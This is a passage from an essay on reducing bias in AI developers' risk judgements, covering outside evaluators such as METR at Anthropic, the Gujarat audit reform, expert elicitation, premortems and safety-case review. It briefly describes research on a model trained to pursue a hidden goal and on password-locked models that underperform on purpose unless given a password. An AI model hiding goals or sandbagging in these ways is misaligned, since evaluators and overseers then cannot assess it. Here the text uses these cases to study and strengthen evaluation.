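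Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, with most reported readings just below it. When engineers measured again, 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

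A clean report also became much more informative. About 44% of readings at factories under the old system were really over the limit, and a clean report lowered the chance of a violation only to about 34%. Under the new system, a clean report lowered it from about 38% to 8%. (This assumes that auditors never reported a legal reading as a violation.)

The factories under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones. Those factories faced the greatest risk from honest reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories that submitted audits.

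Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The new system also didn't end false reporting. It may help AI developers less, because many of Gujarat's auditors knowingly made up numbers, while AI evaluators are more likely to be biased without realising it. In the role experiments with buyers' and sellers' agents, even agents on a fixed fee favoured their own side.

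### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express, they would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company follows its stated practices. OpenAI promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had received company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of its own risk assessors. How much this resembles the Gujarat reform depends on who chooses and pays the evaluators, what they can see and publish, and whether anyone acts on their findings.

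**Payment.** METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This is better than the old system in Gujarat. But AI companies give METR the model access and free usage it needs for its research, so it would still lose something if a company ended the relationship. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard that evaluators hold no shares in the company.

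Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries some of the experts cited in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The choice can matter even when evaluators are honest, because a company can pick one whose views it already likes. In Gujarat, randomly assigning environmental auditors to industrial plants removed this kind of choice.

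METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. In December, thezvi complained that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was providing the full access it had promised.

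An earlier experiment at Anthropic suggests that evaluators' access to a model matters a great deal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to pursue a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, and a hidden goal is different from a dangerous capability.

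Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in a few categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly that a removal was unjustified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These terms are better than they might have been, since Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

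Evaluators have different rights. In October the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio had a narrower task, which was to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It needed the company's approval to publish. Johnson wrote on 30 November that SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture had employee-like access too. Anthropic may have widened their access by then, or Johnson may have overlooked the differences.

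METR can't stop a release. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, which can order a bank to change what it does. The regulator in Gujarat could likewise cut off the factories' electricity.

Bank examiners can grow too close to the banks they supervise. After the financial crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to challenge them.

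#### Is this a real check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. METR is small, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks that many of METR's staff would have to withdraw from the work under the standards for financial auditors.

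This is a serious objection, because the role experiments suggest that people absorb the views of those they work for, and sharing an office is unlikely to help. But METR concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration" while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, an awkward time to contradict the company. This case shows that METR will publish findings the company might not like, although one case can't show that METR is unbiased.

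McCandlish says the November assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat. The assessment still shows how redactions weaken a review. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports. When outsiders can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator has less reason to be biased.

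Nobody checks evaluators' accuracy the way the engineers in Gujarat checked the auditors', by repeating their readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI version could use a model with a hidden but harmless ability. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) have already built "password-locked" models, which perform badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. A regulator could mix such models in with real ones and publish how often each evaluator finds the hidden ability.

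### What the law requires

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

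California's SB-53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists both SB-53 and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency bills that Anthropic supported. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluation in a September 2026 White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but no court can enforce the accord.

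In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules that would go further, requiring some developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and allowing a government agency to block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

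A power to block releases would supply much of what current arrangements lack. But a company that hires its own evaluator still chooses who judges it, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. A regulator could instead assign evaluators from an approved list and collect the fees itself. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do the work. Gujarat's reform drew on about 40 audit firms, whereas METR is the only evaluator known to have reached the top level of access at Anthropic by October. If a regulator had only two or three evaluators to choose from, assigning them at random would change little and might send a biosecurity group to examine automated AI research.

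### Separate estimates before discussion

Companies will still make most determinations themselves for now, so how their experts reach a judgement also matters. One easy change is to have each expert write down an estimate before anyone speaks.

In a typical version, each expert reads the same evidence and privately records a probability of danger, with reasons. A facilitator then shows the group all the estimates and reasons without names. The experts discuss their differences and privately record second estimates, which the facilitator averages. This should help with the smoky-room problem, because the experts record their first estimates before they can see whether the others seem worried.

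Written reasons matter as much as the numbers. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of groups whose members each knew something the others did not. When members had to pool their information to find the right answer, groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups in which everyone had all the information. They spent most of their time discussing what everyone already knew. At an AI company, the only tester who saw a model do something strange may never mention it.

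The evidence on discussion is mixed. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions several times. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but their average answer did not become more accurate. Navajas and colleagues (2018) found that discussion helped a lot. They asked a crowd of 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

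The students in the first study mostly saw numbers, while the groups in the second could explain themselves, which may account for the difference. This is a reason to include a discussion after the private estimates. But neither study had a boss in the room or a launch date, and both asked questions with known answers.

Private estimates also make it easy to protect against the recency effect. A facilitator could give half the experts the evidence in one order and half in the other. In the earlier example of belief adjustment, where people ended at 0.375 or 0.625 depending on the order, the average would be the correct 0.5. With real evidence, the order effects won't cancel so exactly, and nobody appears to have tested this method with AI evaluators.

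Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the human experts with language models, which give estimates and revise them over several rounds. This makes the process easier for outsiders to repeat and inspect. But an estimate can be repeatable and still wrong, and models trained on similar text may share blind spots. It would be especially awkward for a developer to rely on its own model's estimate of how dangerous that model's successor is.

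### Giving more weight to well-calibrated experts

If three experts put the chance of danger at 3%, 5% and 15%, the average is 7.7%, which is above a 5% action point. If the company excludes the third expert because of a history of bad estimates, the average falls to 4%. If the company instead has good reason to trust the third expert most, and gives that expert's estimate 60% of the weight and the others 20% each, the weighted average is 10.6%.

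The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for setting these weights by testing the experts. Each expert first answers questions in their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Over ten questions, about nine of the ranges should contain the truth. If only four do, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 tries.

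Each expert *e* gets a calibration score, *C*, for how well their ranges match the truth, and an information score, *I*, for how narrow the ranges are. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. For the rest,

$$w_e \propto C_e \times I_e$$

The information score stops people from doing well by giving enormous ranges that are always right and tell nobody anything.

Scientists used the method on the Caribbean island of Montserrat after the Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995. Willy Aspinall, who organised the elicitations, describes its use in *A Route to More Tractable Expert Advice* (2010). The volcano's behaviour was hard to predict and the scientists disagreed, but officials needed a single set of probabilities to decide about evacuation. Even with this process, an eruption in June 1997 killed at least 19 people inside the area the authorities had closed.

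The best measure of the method's value comes from *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which set the weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the others. On a combined measure of calibration and information, Cooke's weights beat a simple average in 26 of 33 studies. The weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the simple average but slightly less well calibrated. When a company must not underestimate a danger, a narrower range may not be an advantage if it leaves out the true value more often.

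AI companies could easily find test questions. They could ask evaluators to predict a new model's score before the test, or the result of a laboratory trial before it ends. A useful test would have been the survey in which most biosecurity experts failed to foresee how soon models would match virologists. But an expert who predicts test scores well may know little about what attackers would do with a model. Whoever picks the questions can also influence which experts get the most weight, so the company should choose them before it knows what the experts think.

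### Imagining the disaster first

A team that expects a safe launch can easily list reasons why it is safe. In a premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007, the organiser tells the team to assume the plan has already failed. Each person spends a few minutes writing down why, and the group then collects the reasons one at a time.

Before a model is released, a facilitator might say, "It is six months from now, and someone has used this model to make a biological weapon. How did they do it?" A tester who then mentioned that the filter misses requests in a less common language would sound helpful rather than disloyal. For the same reason, the exercise might have suited the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off. It may also lead people to treat a lucky escape as a disaster that almost happened. In research on near misses, seeing an escape this way made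 people more cautious.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer and more specific explanations for an event when they treated it as certain. They did not measure whether the explanations were correct, so their study doesn't support the claim Klein based on it, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

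Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested this more directly by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways. This is useful if they were overconfident, but a premortem might also lower people's confidence in a good plan. Vivid stories can also make an unlikely disaster seem probable. A company could balance this with a second exercise in which it imagines that it delayed the model for a year and the danger turned out not to be real.

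### Attacking the safety case

A safety case lays out every step of the argument that a system is safe. But writing one requires looking for evidence that supports this conclusion, which can easily convince the author that it is true.

One of the British air force's Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open. The air force had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it signed off the work without checking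 it properly.

Barrett and colleagues suggest assigning separate people, some from the developer and some from outside, whose only goal would be to find flaws in an AI safety case. They would look for "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a step in the argument. If the case includes the argument that a model can't help attackers because it failed a set of hacking tests, a challenger might point out that the testers gave it only an hour, or that attackers have better scaffolds.

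The developer must then show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system, or change the argument. Because a team can't investigate every doubt at once, Barrett and colleagues propose ranking them by how likely each is to be right, how much it would weaken the case, and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer under pressure might start with the easy ones, so the challengers should be able to see the whole list and tell the decision-makers which doubts are still open.

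Challengers should also watch for changes to the claim itself. It is hard to defend the claim that a model poses no cyber risk. It is easier to defend the claim that the chance of damage above a certain size is below some percentage, and that claim may be more honest. But a team could also keep weakening its claim until the evidence supports it, and executives might notice only that confidence had gone up. There is no accepted standard yet for how much confidence is enough for an advanced AI model.

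METR has already done something similar with Anthropic's reports. In its review of the company's first sabotage risk report, METR (2025) says it read drafts with and without redactions and obtained further evidence that Anthropic had not made public. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion and found the redactions justified on balance. In 2026 it was more willing to object, most clearly to the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

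A review of this kind still starts from the company's argument, so it will catch a weak step more easily than a danger nobody thought to include. An official critic can also become a formality. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth et al., 2001) found that people assigned to argue against a group stimulated less useful thinking than people who sincerely disagreed. Companies would do better to choose challengers who already doubt the conclusion, and to reward them for the flaws they find.

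### Training people to notice bias

Instead of changing the procedure, a company could train the people who make the judgements. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) tested a single training session that used either a computer game or a video. The training covered six biases, including confirmation bias, which is looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes. The game let people make biased judgements, gave them feedback and had them practise. The game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and at least 24% two months later, while the video reduced it by at least 19% both times.

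These tests resembled the training, so people might only have learned to recognise a type of question. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) therefore used a disguised test. In the study, 290 graduate business students played the game either before or after solving a business case in an ordinary course, and did not know that the case was connected to the training.

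The case was a disguised version of the Challenger launch. A racing team whose engines had been failing had to decide whether to compete on a cold day, using data that left out the races without failures. Students who had already done the training were significantly less likely to choose racing. Their written answers suggested they had considered more evidence against it.

This is encouraging, partly because the decision resembles one that an AI company might face. But the students had no money or career at stake, and the course timetable, not the researchers, decided who trained first. The case also tested the bias that the training covered. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) searched for studies of whether such training lasts or carries over to new situations. They found only 12 that measured its effects after two weeks or more, and one that tested whether it carried over.

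Training in forecasting has a longer record with real events. Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, gave randomly chosen participants in a forecasting tournament less than an hour of training in estimating probabilities. Over four years, the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the others. That improvement is worth an hour of an evaluator's time, but it will rarely change the decision on whether to release a model with a 17% chance of being dangerous.

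Gilbey's team found that explaining biases to pilots had almost no effect, so practice with feedback is probably better than a lecture. Neither is likely to remove organisational pressure. An evaluator who has learned to spot confirmation bias may judge the evidence better but will still face the same launch date and competitors.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Bias it targets | Best evidence | Is the evidence from AI? |
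|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid evaluators | Organisational pressure | Randomised experiment with 473 factories: about 80% fewer false reports of compliance | No |
| Outside evaluators with deep access | Organisational pressure, lost warnings | METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August Risk Report | Yes, but only one case |
| Private estimates before discussion | Silence and conformity, recency effect if the order of evidence varies | Experiments on factual questions, with mixed results for discussion | No |
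| Weighting by tested calibration | Overconfidence | Better than a simple average in 26 of 33 studies, mainly because estimates were more informative | No |
| Premortem | Complacency, reluctance to voice doubts | Experiment with 178 people: lower confidence in a plan, accuracy not measured | No |
| Separate team attacking the safety case | Motivated reasoning | The Nimrod inquiry and METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, neither of which measured the effect | Partly |
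| Debiasing training | Confirmation bias and a few others | Laboratory experiments and one disguised test with 290 students | No |
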